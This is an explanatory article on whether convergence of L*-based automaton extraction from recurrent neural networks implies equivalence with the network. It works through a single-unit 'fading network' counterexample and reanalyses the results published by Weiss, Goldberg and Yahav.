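# Whether convergence of an extracted automaton implies equivalence with the neural network it came from

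## What are the network, the extracted automaton and the equivalence between them?

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. In the simplest setting, it then accepts or rejects the sequence. Its numerical weights encode whatever rule it has learned, but nobody can read the rule directly from them. Automaton extraction techniques, under development since the early 1990s, try to express the rule as a small state diagram.

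Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, described what is now the best-known extraction procedure. It has *converged* when its own checks find no further disagreement between the network and the extracted automaton, and it then stops. They note that convergence "does not guarantee that R and A are equivalent", meaning that the network R and the automaton A may still give different answers on some sequences. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022), in *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)*, repeated the note unchanged and still described a guarantee as future work.

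### Words, languages and finite automata

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, for example {0, 1}. A word is a finite, possibly empty, sequence of symbols, and the empty word is written ε. A language is any set of words. Words have no maximum length, so even a two-symbol alphabet gives infinitely many of them, which causes most of the difficulty with equivalence.

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has finitely many states, one of which is the initial state. Each state is either accepting or rejecting and has exactly one outgoing transition for each symbol. To read a word, the DFA starts in the initial state and follows the transition for each symbol in turn. It accepts the word if it finishes in an accepting state.

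A DFA for the language of binary words that contain at least one 1 needs only two states, drawn as circles. The left circle is the initial state, which rejects and means "no 1 so far". An arrow labelled 0 loops back to it, and an arrow labelled 1 leads to the right circle, which accepts. Both arrows out of the right circle loop back to it, because later symbols can't undo a 1. On the word 0010, the DFA stays in the left state for two symbols, moves to the right state on the third and remains there, so it accepts the word.

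Other DFAs accept the same language. For example, splitting the right circle into two accepting states, "last symbol was 0" and "last symbol was 1", gives a DFA with three states instead of two. Two DFAs are equivalent if they accept the same set of words, and a DFA is minimal if no equivalent DFA has fewer states. Two states within one DFA are equivalent, and can be merged, if every continuation is either accepted from both or rejected from both. The two circles above are not equivalent because the empty continuation is rejected from one and accepted from the other.

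A program can easily check whether two DFAs are equivalent by running both in parallel and looking at every pair of states that they can reach together. There are finitely many pairs, and the DFAs are equivalent if no pair combines an accepting state with a rejecting one. This check cannot be applied to a network, because a network does not come with a finite list of states.

The regular languages are those that some DFA accepts. Many simple languages are not regular, such as the language of balanced parentheses. To recognise it, a machine must track how many parentheses are open, and that number can exceed any fixed number of states.

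### The network as a state machine

A recurrent network keeps a state vector h, a list of real numbers that starts at a fixed h₀. For each input symbol x, an update function g(h, x) returns the next vector. After the last symbol, a function f(h) turns the final vector into "accept" or "reject". In the oldest design, the Elman network, g multiplies the state and the input by weight matrices, adds a constant vector and applies the squashing function tanh: g(h, x) = tanh(Wₓx + Wₕh + b). The LSTM and the GRU, which Weiss and colleagues used in their experiments, have more complex update functions but fit the same definition.

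The network nearly fits the definition of a DFA, since it has an initial state, exactly one successor for each state and symbol, and an accept-or-reject verdict for every state. Weiss and colleagues therefore describe it as a deterministic state machine that may have infinitely many states.

A network with infinitely many states can still be equivalent to a finite automaton, as a toy network with one unit shows. Let h₀ = 1/2 and g(h, x) = (h + x)/2, and let the network accept when h is greater than 1/2. Reading a 0 halves h, and reading a 1 moves it halfway towards 1. In exact arithmetic, every word leads to a different value of h: 0 and 1 lead to 1/4 and 3/4, the four words of length two lead to 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, and so on. The network therefore has infinitely many states, but it accepts exactly the words that end in 1, and a DFA with two states does that too.

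If the threshold moves from 1/2 to 1/√2 (about 0.707) and nothing else changes, the network still accepts the word 1 (0.75) but rejects 01 (0.625). In effect, it compares the word, most recent symbol first, with the binary digits of 1/√2. Those digits never settle into a repeating pattern, and a machine with finitely many states can only make this comparison against digits that do, so no DFA of any size is equivalent to this network. The case is artificial, since no computer stores 1/√2 exactly, but Weiss and colleagues point out that in practice some recurrent architectures can learn to count, and that a DFA may then be unable to represent what they learned. Someone starting an extraction usually doesn't know whether an equivalent DFA exists.

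### Three comparisons, and what "same" means

People train a network on examples from a target language, the set of words they want it to accept. That makes three things to compare: the target language, the network and the automaton.

Comparing the network with the target language shows whether training worked. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it scored 100% on 40,000 training words and 2,000 test words, but it also accepts "25.net", which is not an email address. Comparing the automaton with the target language shows whether the automaton is a good rule for the original task. Only comparing the automaton with the network shows whether the automaton describes the network, and the 2018 note is about this comparison. An automaton equivalent to the email network would also have to accept "25.net".

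Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, complained that research on extracting rules from networks confuses two of these. *Fidelity* is the share of test examples on which the rules give the network's answer, and *accuracy* is the share on which they give the right answer:

- fidelity = 1 − Prob(rules(x) ≠ network(x))
- accuracy = 1 − Prob(rules(x) ≠ target(x))

Extracted rules can't match both the network and the target on a test example that the network gets wrong, so either their fidelity to the network or their accuracy suffers. Zhou concluded that anyone who wants to understand the network should ignore accuracy altogether, and that rules which outperform the network are a bad sign because they can't be showing how it works.

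An extracted automaton can match the target language much more closely than it matches the network. In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) trained 25 small networks on 1,000 words from a language with a ten-state DFA, then extracted automata from them. On random words of length 1,000, the networks were wrong 4.59% of the time on average, while the smallest extracted DFAs that fitted the training data were wrong 0.02% of the time. This is an excellent result for recovering the underlying grammar, which was Omlin and Giles's goal. But the DFAs were noticeably less accurate as descriptions of the networks. The two differ wherever the network is wrong and the DFA is right, so on average they must have differed on at least about 4.5% of these words.

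An automaton can be "the same" as a network in several senses. *Agreement* means that the two gave the same answer on every word that somebody tested. *Approximate agreement* means that, on words drawn from a stated distribution, they differ with at most some small probability, such as one in a thousand. *Equivalence* means that they give the same answer on every finite word. Jacobsson's 2005 review, *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, describes the field as a search for models that mimic the network "to a satisfactory degree", which is a much weaker requirement than equivalence. Weiss and colleagues also seek something weaker, an automaton "observably equivalent" to the network, and call exact equality a much more difficult task. Their wording can mislead, though, because they sometimes write that an extraction "reached equivalence" when they mean that it converged.

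Two automata can agree on almost every word in a random test and still not be equivalent. For example, the two-state DFA for "at least one 1" and a one-state DFA that accepts everything differ at each length only on the word made entirely of zeros. A test on random words of length 30 will find a difference about once in a billion draws. Yet the two DFAs differ on infinitely many words, and the one-state DFA doesn't capture the rule at all.

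### Reading an automaton off the state space

Omlin and Giles noticed that the state vectors of a trained network tend to cluster, and guessed that the clusters correspond to DFA states. Their procedure divides the output range of each of the N neurons into q equal intervals, which splits the state space into q^N cells. It then explores from the initial vector, feeding in each symbol and recording which cell contains the resulting vector. Each cell reached for the first time becomes a new DFA state, and the first vector to reach it represents the whole cell. The network's classification of that vector determines whether the state accepts or rejects, and the vector's successors determine the outgoing transitions. When the exploration reaches a cell it has already visited, it records the transition and goes no further along that path. The procedure stops when it finds no new cells.

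In the worked example, a network with two neurons learns to accept words without three consecutive 0s. With q = 3 there are nine cells, and the exploration reaches six of them before it finds no new ones. A standard minimisation algorithm then merges the redundant states. A DFA built from cells in this way is called an *abstraction* of the network.

Since the number of cells is finite, the procedure always ends and returns a DFA, even when no correct DFA exists for the network. For example, the toy network with the threshold 1/√2 can be explored using two cells, one on each side of the threshold. The initial vector 1/2 represents the lower cell. From there, a 0 leads to 1/4, in the same cell, and a 1 leads to 3/4, which represents the upper cell. From 3/4, a 0 leads to 3/8, in the lower cell, and a 1 leads to 7/8, in the upper cell. No new cells appear, so the exploration ends with an abstraction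 that accepts every word ending in 1, but the network rejects 01. The abstraction gets this word wrong because 1/4 shares a cell with 1/2 and the procedure only followed transitions from 1/2, so it missed that a 1 from 1/4 does not cross the threshold.

The extracted DFA also depends on q. Omlin and Giles got different DFAs from the same network at different values of q, and chose the smallest of the several that fitted all the training data.

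### Learning an automaton from queries

The other family of methods goes back to Angluin's *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987), which was not about neural networks. In its algorithm, L*, a learner identifies an unknown regular language by asking a teacher two kinds of question. In a *membership query*, the learner asks whether a given word is in the language. In an *equivalence query*, it asks whether a given DFA recognizes the language, and if not, the teacher returns a word that the DFA misclassifies, called a *counterexample*. Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) also studies other kinds of query, such as subset and disjointness queries, but membership and equivalence queries are enough to learn regular languages.

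L* keeps a table with rows labelled by prefixes, which are words that lead to the states of the DFA under construction, and columns labelled by suffixes, which it uses to tell states apart. The entry for prefix s and suffix e is the answer to the membership query for s followed by e. L* provisionally treats prefixes with identical rows as the same state.

Suppose the unknown language is the set of binary words with at least two 1s. The learner starts with ε as its only prefix and only suffix. It asks whether ε and its one-symbol extensions, 0 and 1, are in the language, and the answer is "no" each time. The table is now *closed*, meaning that every one-symbol extension has the same row as some prefix, so every transition has a target state. (If an extension had a new row, the learner would have made it a prefix and asked about its extensions.) From a closed table the learner builds a *hypothesis*,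 here a single state that rejects everything. This hypothesis fits all the answers so far but is wrong, and the learner needs an equivalence query to discover the error.

Suppose the teacher returns the counterexample 11. In the original version of L*, the learner adds 11 and its prefix 1 to the table's prefixes, while the version that Weiss and colleagues present adds a suffix instead. In the original version, ε and 1 now have identical rows, but appending a 1 to each gives different results, "no" for 1 and "yes" for 11. The two prefixes can't lead to the same state, so the learner adds 1 as a suffix and fills in the table again.

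| Prefix | followed by ε | followed by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ε | no | no |
| 1 | no | yes |
| 11 | yes | yes |
| 0 (extension of ε) | no | no |
| 10 (extension of 1) | no | yes |
| 110 (extension of 11) | yes | yes |
| 111 (extension of 11) | yes | yes |

There are three different rows, so the DFA has three states, which represent having read no 1s, one 1, and at least two 1s. The row of each extension shows where its transition goes. For instance, 10 has the same row as 1, so reading a 0 after one 1 leaves the DFA in the same state. The learner proposes this DFA, the teacher answers yes, and the algorithm ends.

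Angluin showed that this works for every regular language. If two prefixes have different rows, some suffix puts one of them in the language but not the other, so no correct DFA can send both to the same state. Fisman calls this match between states and possible continuations the residuality property in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages*, and learning algorithms of this type typically rely on it. The table therefore never has more distinct rows than the minimal DFA has states. Each counterexample forces at least one new distinct row, so if the minimal DFA has n states, the learner proposes at most n − 1 wrong hypotheses before the right one. It returns a minimal DFA for the language in time polynomial in the number of states, the size of the alphabet and the length of the longest counterexample.

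All of this assumes that the language is regular and that the teacher answers every equivalence query correctly. If the language were not regular, the loop would never end with a correct teacher, because every hypothesis is a DFA and no DFA recognizes a non-regular language.

To extract an automaton from a network, one uses the network as the teacher and lets L* learn the language that the network actually accepts, including its mistakes. Running the network on a word answers a membership query. Equivalence queries are harder because the network's states are vectors of real numbers, and nobody can list them all and compare them with the states of a DFA. More membership queries don't establish equivalence, since infinitely many regular languages fit any finite set of answers. A network's weights determine an answer for every word, whereas in *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive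 Teacher* (Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot, 2026) the language itself may be only partly specified and any of several solutions will do.

Weiss and colleagues call the exact equivalence query "likely to be intractable" and approximate it by comparing the hypothesis with an abstraction of the network. Another approximation is to compare the hypothesis with the network on random words. With either method, a "yes" may be wrong, so Angluin's guarantee no longer applies. L* still ensures that the hypothesis is a smallest DFA consistent with the membership answers so far, but the one-state DFA that rejected every word also met that condition.

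## What has been checked when the extraction converges?

To answer an equivalence query, Weiss and colleagues compare L*'s hypothesis with an abstraction of the network. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) describes three actors in this process: the hypothesis, the abstraction and the network. If the hypothesis and the abstraction differ on some word, at least one of them is wrong about the network, and running the network on that word shows which. If they agree on every word, the extraction has converged and returns the hypothesis.

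Convergence therefore proves something only about two finite automata. The network affects the comparison only through its results on the words that the program ran on it, so the value of convergence depends on those words.

### Exploring both automata in parallel

The program builds the abstraction while it walks through the hypothesis. It starts with some partition of the network's state space and pairs the cell containing the initial network state h₀ with the initial state of the hypothesis. For each symbol, it then feeds that symbol to the network from h₀, follows the same symbol in the hypothesis, and pairs the cell containing the new network state with the new hypothesis state.

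As in Omlin and Giles's procedure, the program follows transitions only from the first network state it expands in each cell. When another word leads into the same cell, the program checks the network's answer on that word and checks that the pairing still fits, but it does not extend the word.

The pairing is enough to compare the two DFAs because L* always proposes a minimal hypothesis. No two hypothesis states are equivalent, so if the abstraction is equivalent to the hypothesis, each cell must correspond to exactly one hypothesis state. A cell that corresponds to two is therefore a contradiction, though several cells may correspond to the same hypothesis state because the abstraction need not be minimal. If the exploration ends without a contradiction, the pairing matches the two initial states, accepting states with accepting states, and every transition with a transition, so the two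 DFAs are equivalent.

### What happens when they disagree

The simpler kind of disagreement is a *classification conflict*, in which a word w leads the network to an accepting state and the hypothesis to a rejecting one, or the other way round. Running the network on w has already shown that w is a counterexample, so the program returns it to L*, which builds a new hypothesis.

A *partitioning conflict* (a "clustering conflict" in the 2018 paper) takes more work to handle. It occurs when two words, w₁ and w₂, lead into the same cell but to different hypothesis states. Because the hypothesis is minimal, some separating suffix s leads to acceptance from one of these states and to rejection from the other. The program finds s without using the network, by running the hypothesis from both states in parallel until one copy accepts and the other rejects.

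The hypothesis now classifies w₁s and w₂s (each word followed by s) differently. The abstraction classifies them the same way, because they pass through the same cell and then read the same symbols. One of the two DFAs must be wrong, so the program runs the network on w₁s and w₂s. If the network disagrees with the hypothesis on either word, that word is a counterexample to the hypothesis. If the network agrees with the hypothesis on both, then the network itself distinguishes w₁ from w₂, and the partition should not have put them in one cell. The program then splits the cell and restarts the exploration.

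For example, suppose a network accepts exactly the words with at least two 1s, L* has proposed the correct DFA with three states ("no 1s", "one 1", "at least two 1s"), and the partition still has only one cell. The words ε and 0 lead to the hypothesis state "no 1s". The word 1 leads to "one 1" but falls in the same cell, which is a partitioning conflict. Both hypothesis states reject, so the empty suffix does not separate them, but the suffix 1 does. The program therefore appends 1 to each of the three words and tests 1, 01 and 11. The network rejects 1 and 01 and accepts 11, as the hypothesis does, so the program splits the cell.

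When several earlier words have reached the cell, as in this example, the program tests each one with the suffix and splits the cell only if none gives a counterexample. If it finds several counterexamples, it returns the shortest, because Weiss and colleagues found that long ones often made the hypothesis much larger without making it generalise well.

### Splitting a cell

A split has to separate the network state that caused the conflict from the states that reached the cell earlier. It should also put similar states on the correct side, or the program will have to split again for every new state. Weiss and colleagues use a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points with as wide a margin as possible, in a version that can draw curved boundaries. Each split turns one cell into two and leaves the others unchanged, and a decision tree records the splits. The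 classifier may not separate the new state from every earlier one, but it will separate it from at least one, and a later exploration can split the cell again. The program keeps the partition from one equivalence query to the next.

The check is very weak at the start, when a single cell covers the whole state space. For the "at least two 1s" network, L*'s first hypothesis is a single state that rejects everything. The program runs ε, 0 and 1. The network also rejects all three, and the only cell corresponds to the only hypothesis state, so the check finds no conflict and accepts a DFA that is wrong about every word the network accepts.

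Weiss and colleagues took two measures against this problem. They supply one word that the network accepts and one that it rejects, and test both at every equivalence query. In the example, the supplied word 11 would expose the error. They also make the first split much more aggressive than the later ones, which use a support vector machine. For the first split, the program finds the d dimensions in which the new network state differs most from the average of the earlier ones, and cuts the whole state space at the midpoint between the two in each of those dimensions. With d = 10, their usual setting, this gives up to 1,024 cells at once. A user who suspects that an extraction has converged too soon can increase d.

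For some experiments in the extended version, Weiss and colleagues replaced the two supplied words with random ones. Whenever the check was about to accept, it also tested 100 random words of length 0 to 10. When they repeated these extractions without the random words or the aggressive split, the check accepted most of L*'s first hypotheses without finding a counterexample. They explain that, at this stage, the hypothesis and the abstraction reflect only the network's answers on very short words and "have not yet diverged". Two DFAs based on so little information about the network can easily be equivalent to each other.

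### What is guaranteed

When the check rejects a hypothesis, it is always right, because it has run the network on the counterexample, so it is useful for finding mistakes. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to accept words in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, with letters scattered among them. The network scored 100% on 20,000 training words and 2,000 test words, and after 9.5 seconds L* proposed the correct DFA for the target language. Someone who only wanted to confirm that training had worked might have stopped there. After another 85 seconds, the check found that the network accepts "aca11", which is not in the target language because it contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5. After 400 seconds the extraction had reached a DFA with 118 states without converging.

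The extracted automaton is also guaranteed to be no larger than necessary to describe the network, though it can be too small. L* separates two states only when the network's answers distinguish them, so, as Weiss and colleagues put it, concrete input to the network justifies every state of the extracted automaton. Likewise, the program splits a cell only after finding two words in it that the network distinguishes.

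Neither guarantee depends on convergence. For some networks, the extraction would take very long and produce more than 30,000 states, so Weiss and colleagues set a time or size limit and return L*'s last hypothesis when the extraction reaches that limit. Every state of that hypothesis has the same justification as the states of a converged one. Convergence adds equivalence between the hypothesis and the abstraction, but we learn little about the network from this unless the abstraction is right.

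When the extraction converges, the program has run the network on only finitely many words. Suppose the final exploration reaches k cells and the alphabet has m symbols. The program follows each symbol from one network state per cell, so it runs the network on 1 + km words, including the empty word. None of these words is longer than k symbols, because the proper prefixes of each word all lead to different cells. Earlier explorations and L*'s membership queries may have covered other words. For every remaining word, the result depends on the assumption that the network treats all the states in a cell alike.

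### One sampled state per cell

As in Omlin and Giles's procedure, the abstraction takes each cell's label and outgoing transitions from one sampled network state h. It therefore assumes that all states in the cell share that label and those transitions, but another state h′ may have a different label or lead to a different cell.

The program may never reach h′. If it does, it checks whether the network accepts there, which can reveal a wrong label. But it does not follow the transitions from h′, since it has already followed those from h. It can therefore miss a difference that appears only one or more symbols later.

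The published code never examines a whole cell. According to the copy of its documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *Lstar Extraction*, the code needs only three functions from a network: one to classify a word, one to return the initial state, and one to return the next state for a given state and symbol. Each call concerns a single word or a single state vector. Checking a whole cell would require showing that all its states have the same label and move into the same cell on each symbol.

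An undated summary from Technion describes a simpler variant that uses random words in place of the abstraction. According to the summary, nobody can truly verify equivalence because there are infinitely many words. This is true when testing words one at a time, but one proof about a whole cell would cover every word that leads into it, even if infinitely many do.

According to Weiss and colleagues, Omlin and Giles treated nearby states alike because they assumed that the network is continuous, so that a small change in the current state causes only a small change in the next one. The assumption is reasonable for these networks, but it isn't enough to justify treating all the states in a cell alike. Two states in one cell may be far apart, and even two close ones can end up on different sides of a boundary after the network reads the next symbol.

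### A network that slowly forgets

A network with one unit can show the whole failure. Let the update be h′ = tanh(0.9h + 6x), where x is 0 or 1. The network starts at h = −1 and accepts when h is greater than 0.1. Reading a 1 pushes h almost to 1, whatever it was before. Reading a 0 moves h towards zero. This *fading network* is continuous, and it is not chaotic because any two states get closer when the network reads the same symbol from both.

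L* first queries the network on ε, 0 and 1. The network rejects ε and 0 and accepts 1, so the automaton needs a second state. L* then queries 10 and 11, and the network accepts both. The table is now closed, and L* builds the two-state DFA for "contains a 1" as its hypothesis.

The check starts with one cell. The program runs ε and 0, which both lead to the hypothesis state "no 1 so far". Then it runs 1, which leads to the hypothesis state "1 seen" but into the same cell. The empty suffix separates the two hypothesis states, so the program compares the network's answers with the hypothesis's on ε, 0 and 1. The hypothesis agrees with the network on all three, so the program has to split the cell.

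Because this is the first split, the program cuts the only dimension halfway between the new state and the average of the earlier ones. The earlier states are −1 and −0.716, which average −0.858, and the new state is 0.99993, so the boundary is at 0.071. (A support vector machine with the published settings would put it at about 0.115, and the rest of the trace would be the same.) The exploration then starts again with two cells.

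| Word | Network state h | Network's answer | Hypothesis state | Cell before the split | Cell after the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | −1 | reject | no 1 so far | only cell | lower |
| 0 | −0.716 | reject | no 1 so far | only cell | lower |
| 1 | 0.99993 | accept | 1 seen | only cell (conflict) | upper |
| 10 | 0.716 | accept | 1 seen | not reached | upper |
| 11 | 0.999998 | accept | 1 seen | not reached | upper |

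After the split, the lower cell corresponds to "no 1 so far" and the upper cell to "1 seen". The upper cell leads back to itself on both symbols, at least from the sampled state 0.99993. No conflicts remain, so the check accepts and the extraction has converged. The final exploration ran five words (1 + km for two cells and two symbols), all of which L* had already queried. The equivalence query therefore gave no new information about which words the network accepts, and the agreement between hypothesis and abstraction is not independent evidence for either.

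Now let the network read more 0s after the 1:

| Number of 0s after the 1 | Network state h | Network's answer | Hypothesis's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.716 | accept | accept |
| 2 | 0.568 | accept | accept |
| 3 | 0.471 | accept | accept |
| 5 | 0.345 | accept | accept |
| 10 | 0.184 | accept | accept |
| 15 | 0.106 | accept | accept |
| 16 | 0.095 | reject | accept |
| 18 | 0.076 | reject | accept |
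| 19 | 0.069 | reject | accept |

The network rejects a 1 followed by sixteen 0s. Since every new 1 resets h to more than 0.999, only the number of 0s since the last 1 matters, and the network accepts exactly the strings with a 1 among the last 16 symbols. The minimal DFA for this language has 17 states. Sixteen accepting states count the 0s since the last 1, from zero to fifteen, and one state rejects. The extracted DFA has two states, consistent with the guarantee that it is never too large.

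Both weaknesses of the single sample appear in the second table. After sixteen 0s, h is still above 0.071, so the network state is in the upper cell, but the network now rejects, while the abstraction labels the whole cell as accepting. After the nineteenth 0, the network state leaves the upper cell, but the abstraction has no transition from the upper cell to the lower one. The hypothesis makes the same mistake, but because L* never queried a word long enough for the network to forget. The two DFAs are equivalent, so they misclassify the same words.

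The extra tests don't find the error either. The hypothesis correctly classifies 1 and ε, the shortest words that the network accepts and rejects, respectively. The 100 random words in the extended version have at most 10 symbols. Any 1 in a word of up to 16 symbols is among the last 16, so the network and the hypothesis agree on all 131,071 words of that length or shorter. The shortest counterexample has 17 symbols. Weiss and colleagues also mention 0 to 100 as a possible range of lengths for the random words, but 100 such words would expose this error in only about one in 800 extractions.

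A later variant of the method has a similar limit. In *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud split cells with flat boundaries, which take less computation than support vector machines. Their check goes through words in order of length, up to the length of the longest training word, which was 15 symbols for two-letter alphabets in their experiments. It can stop earlier, for example when it has gone more than five symbols beyond the length of the last counterexample without finding another. With these settings, the check would never test the fading network on a word of 17 symbols.

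Extraction goes wrong unusually easily on the fading network, because the aggressive first split can cut the network's single dimension only once. In a larger network, the same split can produce hundreds of cells, and the exploration then runs many more words. But even for the fading network, an exploration needs at least 17 cells to run the shortest counterexample, because it never runs a word longer than its number of cells.

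How much the error matters depends on the words the network receives. If 0s and 1s are equally likely, about one in 65,536 long random words ends in sixteen 0s, and the extracted DFA is almost always right. If only one symbol in a hundred is a 1, about 85% of long random words end in sixteen 0s. The network rejects these words, while the extracted DFA accepts nearly all of them.

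## How often have converged automata turned out wrong?

The fading network is an artificial example with a single unit. Convergence might be much more reliable in practice, because trained networks usually have dozens or hundreds of units and the check runs many more words on them. Published experiments show that its reliability depends mostly on the safeguards against stopping too early.

A converged automaton is known to be wrong only if somebody finds a word on which it disagrees with its network. Researchers usually look for such words by running both on a few thousand random words after extraction. This test can miss disagreements, so every published count of wrong automata is a minimum.

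### Networks trained on random automata

In their 2018 paper, Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM or a GRU on each of 54 randomly generated DFAs with five or ten states, and limited each extraction to 30 seconds. They then compared each extracted automaton with its network on the training words and on random words of several lengths, up to 1,000 symbols.

Weiss and colleagues report that 36 of the 54 extractions "reached equivalence" on exactly the target language, but at most 32 can have converged, because their results list 22 with a time of 30 seconds, which means a timeout. Exactly 36 of the extracted automata have as many states as their target, and ten of those came from extractions that timed out. The reported count seems to include every automaton that matched its target, whether or not the equivalence check had accepted it.

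Of the 32 automata that apparently converged, 26 have as many states as the target and five have one more. L* adds a state only when the network's answers require it, so an extra state means the network deviates from its target somewhere. The remaining automaton has two states, although its target needs five.

This two-state automaton is the one obvious failure. Weiss and colleagues report only averages over groups of three networks. In this automaton's group, the automata agreed with their networks on an average of about 93% of random words and 91% of training words. If the other two were nearly perfect, as their sizes suggest, the two-state automaton agreed with its network on only about 80% of random words and 73% of training words. Weiss and colleagues say this extraction reached equivalence "too easily", and suggest a larger first split when sampling shows that an automaton is too simple.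 But by then sampling has already revealed the disagreement that the equivalence check missed.

Besides the one failure in 32, the same list of results contains less obvious failures. Seven of the 18 groups show no timeouts, so all 21 of their automata should have converged. In six of these seven groups, the average agreement is below 100% for at least one set of test words, so at least one automaton in each of the six must have given a different answer from its network on at least one word. At least six of the 21 converged automata were therefore not equivalent to their networks.

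Apart from the two-state automaton, the converged automata were wrong on very few words. For example, the three automata from GRUs with 100 units per layer and five-state targets all have five states. They agreed with their networks on every random word of up to 100 symbols and on 99.96% of those with 1,000 symbols, which corresponds to a disagreement on one word in 3,000. In that case, the automaton was probably the exact target DFA, and the network made a mistake somewhere in the thousand symbols. Such an automaton is an excellent description of the network for most purposes, but it is not equivalent to it.

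### With and without the safeguards

The extended version repeats the experiment with 30 random DFAs and six networks for each, for a total of 180 extractions. Weiss and colleagues again set a limit of 30 seconds, and used both the aggressive first split and the random words. Where the networks had learned their targets perfectly, agreement between automaton and network was 100%. Weiss and colleagues write that convergence does "generally indicate strong similarity".

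These results are averages over ten networks, given to only two decimals, so they would not show a disagreement on one word in 3,000. GRUs with 100 units per layer, trained on ten-state targets, scored 100% on their test sets to the same precision, yet the automata extracted from them had 23.3 states on average. Since the network's answers justify every state, some of these networks must have deviated from their targets in ways that the test sets barely detected.

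Weiss and colleagues then repeated the extractions on the same networks, but limited the first split to one dimension and left out the random words. The table compares the two runs for six of the 18 groups. The last two columns show agreement with the network on random words of 1,000 symbols.

| Network (units per layer) | Target DFA | States, with safeguards | States, without | Counterexamples, with | Counterexamples, without | Agreement, with | Agreement, without |
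|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (100) | 5 states, 3 symbols | 5.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 100% | 64% |
| GRU (100) | 5 states, 3 symbols | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 100% | 66% |
| GRU (500) | 5 states, 5 symbols | 4.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 100% | 74% |
| LSTM (500) | 10 states, 3 symbols | 10.0 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 100% | 55% |
| GRU (500) | 10 states, 3 symbols | 10.0 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 100% | 59% |
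| LSTM (50) | 10 states, 3 symbols | 67.8 | 15.8 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 88% | 65% |

Without the safeguards, the check accepted automata with about two states in 17 of the 18 groups, usually in well under a second and almost always without finding a counterexample. The exception is the group in the last row, whose networks had learned their targets with only 91% accuracy. Agreement between the automata and their networks ranged from 54% to 75% across all 18 groups. This is very poor, because an automaton that always gives the network's more common answer would reach at least 50%.

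The same procedure, run on the same networks, can converge on nearly perfect automata or on nearly useless ones. Someone who reads that an extraction converged also needs to know which safeguards it used.

### Three words are enough to accept a wrong automaton

Weiss and colleagues removed both safeguards together, so we can't tell from their results how much each one contributes. A small example shows that the aggressive split isn't enough on its own. It comes from the Tomita grammars, seven simple languages over {0, 1} that researchers have long used to test extraction methods. The fourth contains every word without three consecutive 0s.

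If a network has learned this language perfectly, it accepts ε, 0 and 1, so L* proposes a single state that accepts everything. The check runs only the same three words and accepts the hypothesis because, as in the "at least two 1s" example, a single hypothesis state can't cause a partitioning conflict.

The aggressive split doesn't help because the program makes it only in response to a first partitioning conflict. Raising the number of dimensions from 10 to 50 would give the same result. The accepted automaton is wrong about 51% of words of length 10 and about 98% of words of length 50, since a long random word almost always contains 000.

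If the program picks a random length from 0 to 10 and then a random word of that length, the word contains 000 about 24% of the time, so 100 such words are practically certain to expose the error. If the program then returns 000 as the counterexample, the original version of L* can build the correct four-state DFA without another counterexample. Supplying one word that the network rejects, as in the 2018 paper, works just as well here.

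The extended version's results fit this explanation. The first counterexample came from the random words for the third, fourth and seventh grammars. These are the only three of the seven that contain ε, 0 and 1, so L*'s first hypothesis for them accepts every word. With the safeguards in place, the program extracted the correct DFA for all seven grammars in under a second each.

### Mistakes that the check caught

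The safeguards apply only to the first few hypotheses. After that, counterexamples have to come from the abstraction, which works very well on some networks.

In one case, the program nearly returned a wrong automaton. The check took so long to find "aca11", the first mistake of the LSTM trained on the digits 1 to 5, that under the 30-second limit from the random-DFA experiments the program would have returned the exact target DFA. That DFA agrees with the network on every training and test word but disagrees with it on "aca11".

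After "aca11", the next twelve counterexamples took between 0.5 and 5.7 seconds each. Four are more words that the network wrongly accepts. The other eight are words that it correctly rejects, but that L* had begun to accept because it generalised too broadly from the network's first mistakes. A single wrong answer from the network can therefore lead to a long series of corrections, which explains how a simple target ended up as a DFA with 118 states.

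For two other languages, Weiss and colleagues compared the abstraction with random search, allowing 400 seconds for each. On the email network, the abstraction found the wrongly accepted "25.net" in 1.6 seconds. Random search found no counterexample beyond the valid address Weiss and colleagues had supplied at the start. Very few random strings resemble an email address, so nearly all are uninformative.

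The other language consists of words with balanced parentheses and any letters in between. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on about 44,600 words each, with parentheses nested up to 11 deep. An automaton can only handle nesting up to some fixed depth, so L* built automata for increasing depths. The abstraction usually returned a counterexample nested one level deeper, such as (()) and then ((())). Each step took between one and fourteen seconds, and the automata reached depth 8 for both networks.

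Random search reached depth 2 for the GRU and depth 3 for the LSTM. Its last counterexample for the LSTM was 24 symbols long and took 231.5 seconds to find. The automata obtained with the abstraction agreed with their networks on 99.98% of the training words, while those from random search agreed on 87.12% (GRU) and 94.19% (LSTM). Only the abstraction led to an unbalanced word that the GRU accepts.

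In this experiment, random search continued until it found a counterexample or ran out of time. If the program had accepted after a fixed number of unsuccessful samples, as such methods normally do, it could easily have converged on an automaton for depth 2. The comparison is good evidence that the abstraction finds counterexamples that random words miss. It doesn't show how often the abstraction itself misses counterexamples, because all of these came from hypotheses that it rejected.

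### Good automata without convergence

An automaton can also agree with its network on every tested word even though the extraction never converged. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU on simple JSON lists, and it scored 100% on 20,000 training words and 2,000 test words. After 3.8 seconds, L* proposed a DFA that matched the target language except that it also accepted lists with a missing last item. The check rejected this DFA and then found that the network accepts various malformed lists, including some with no closing bracket.

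After 400 seconds, the DFA had 441 states and still hadn't passed the check. Yet it agreed with the network on all the training words and all the random words that Weiss and colleagues tried. It may have been nearly equivalent to the network, but with so many states it isn't much easier to read than the network.

Other extractions that hit the time limit gave much worse automata. The last complete hypothesis for the email network had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training words. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small DFA could represent what this network had learned.

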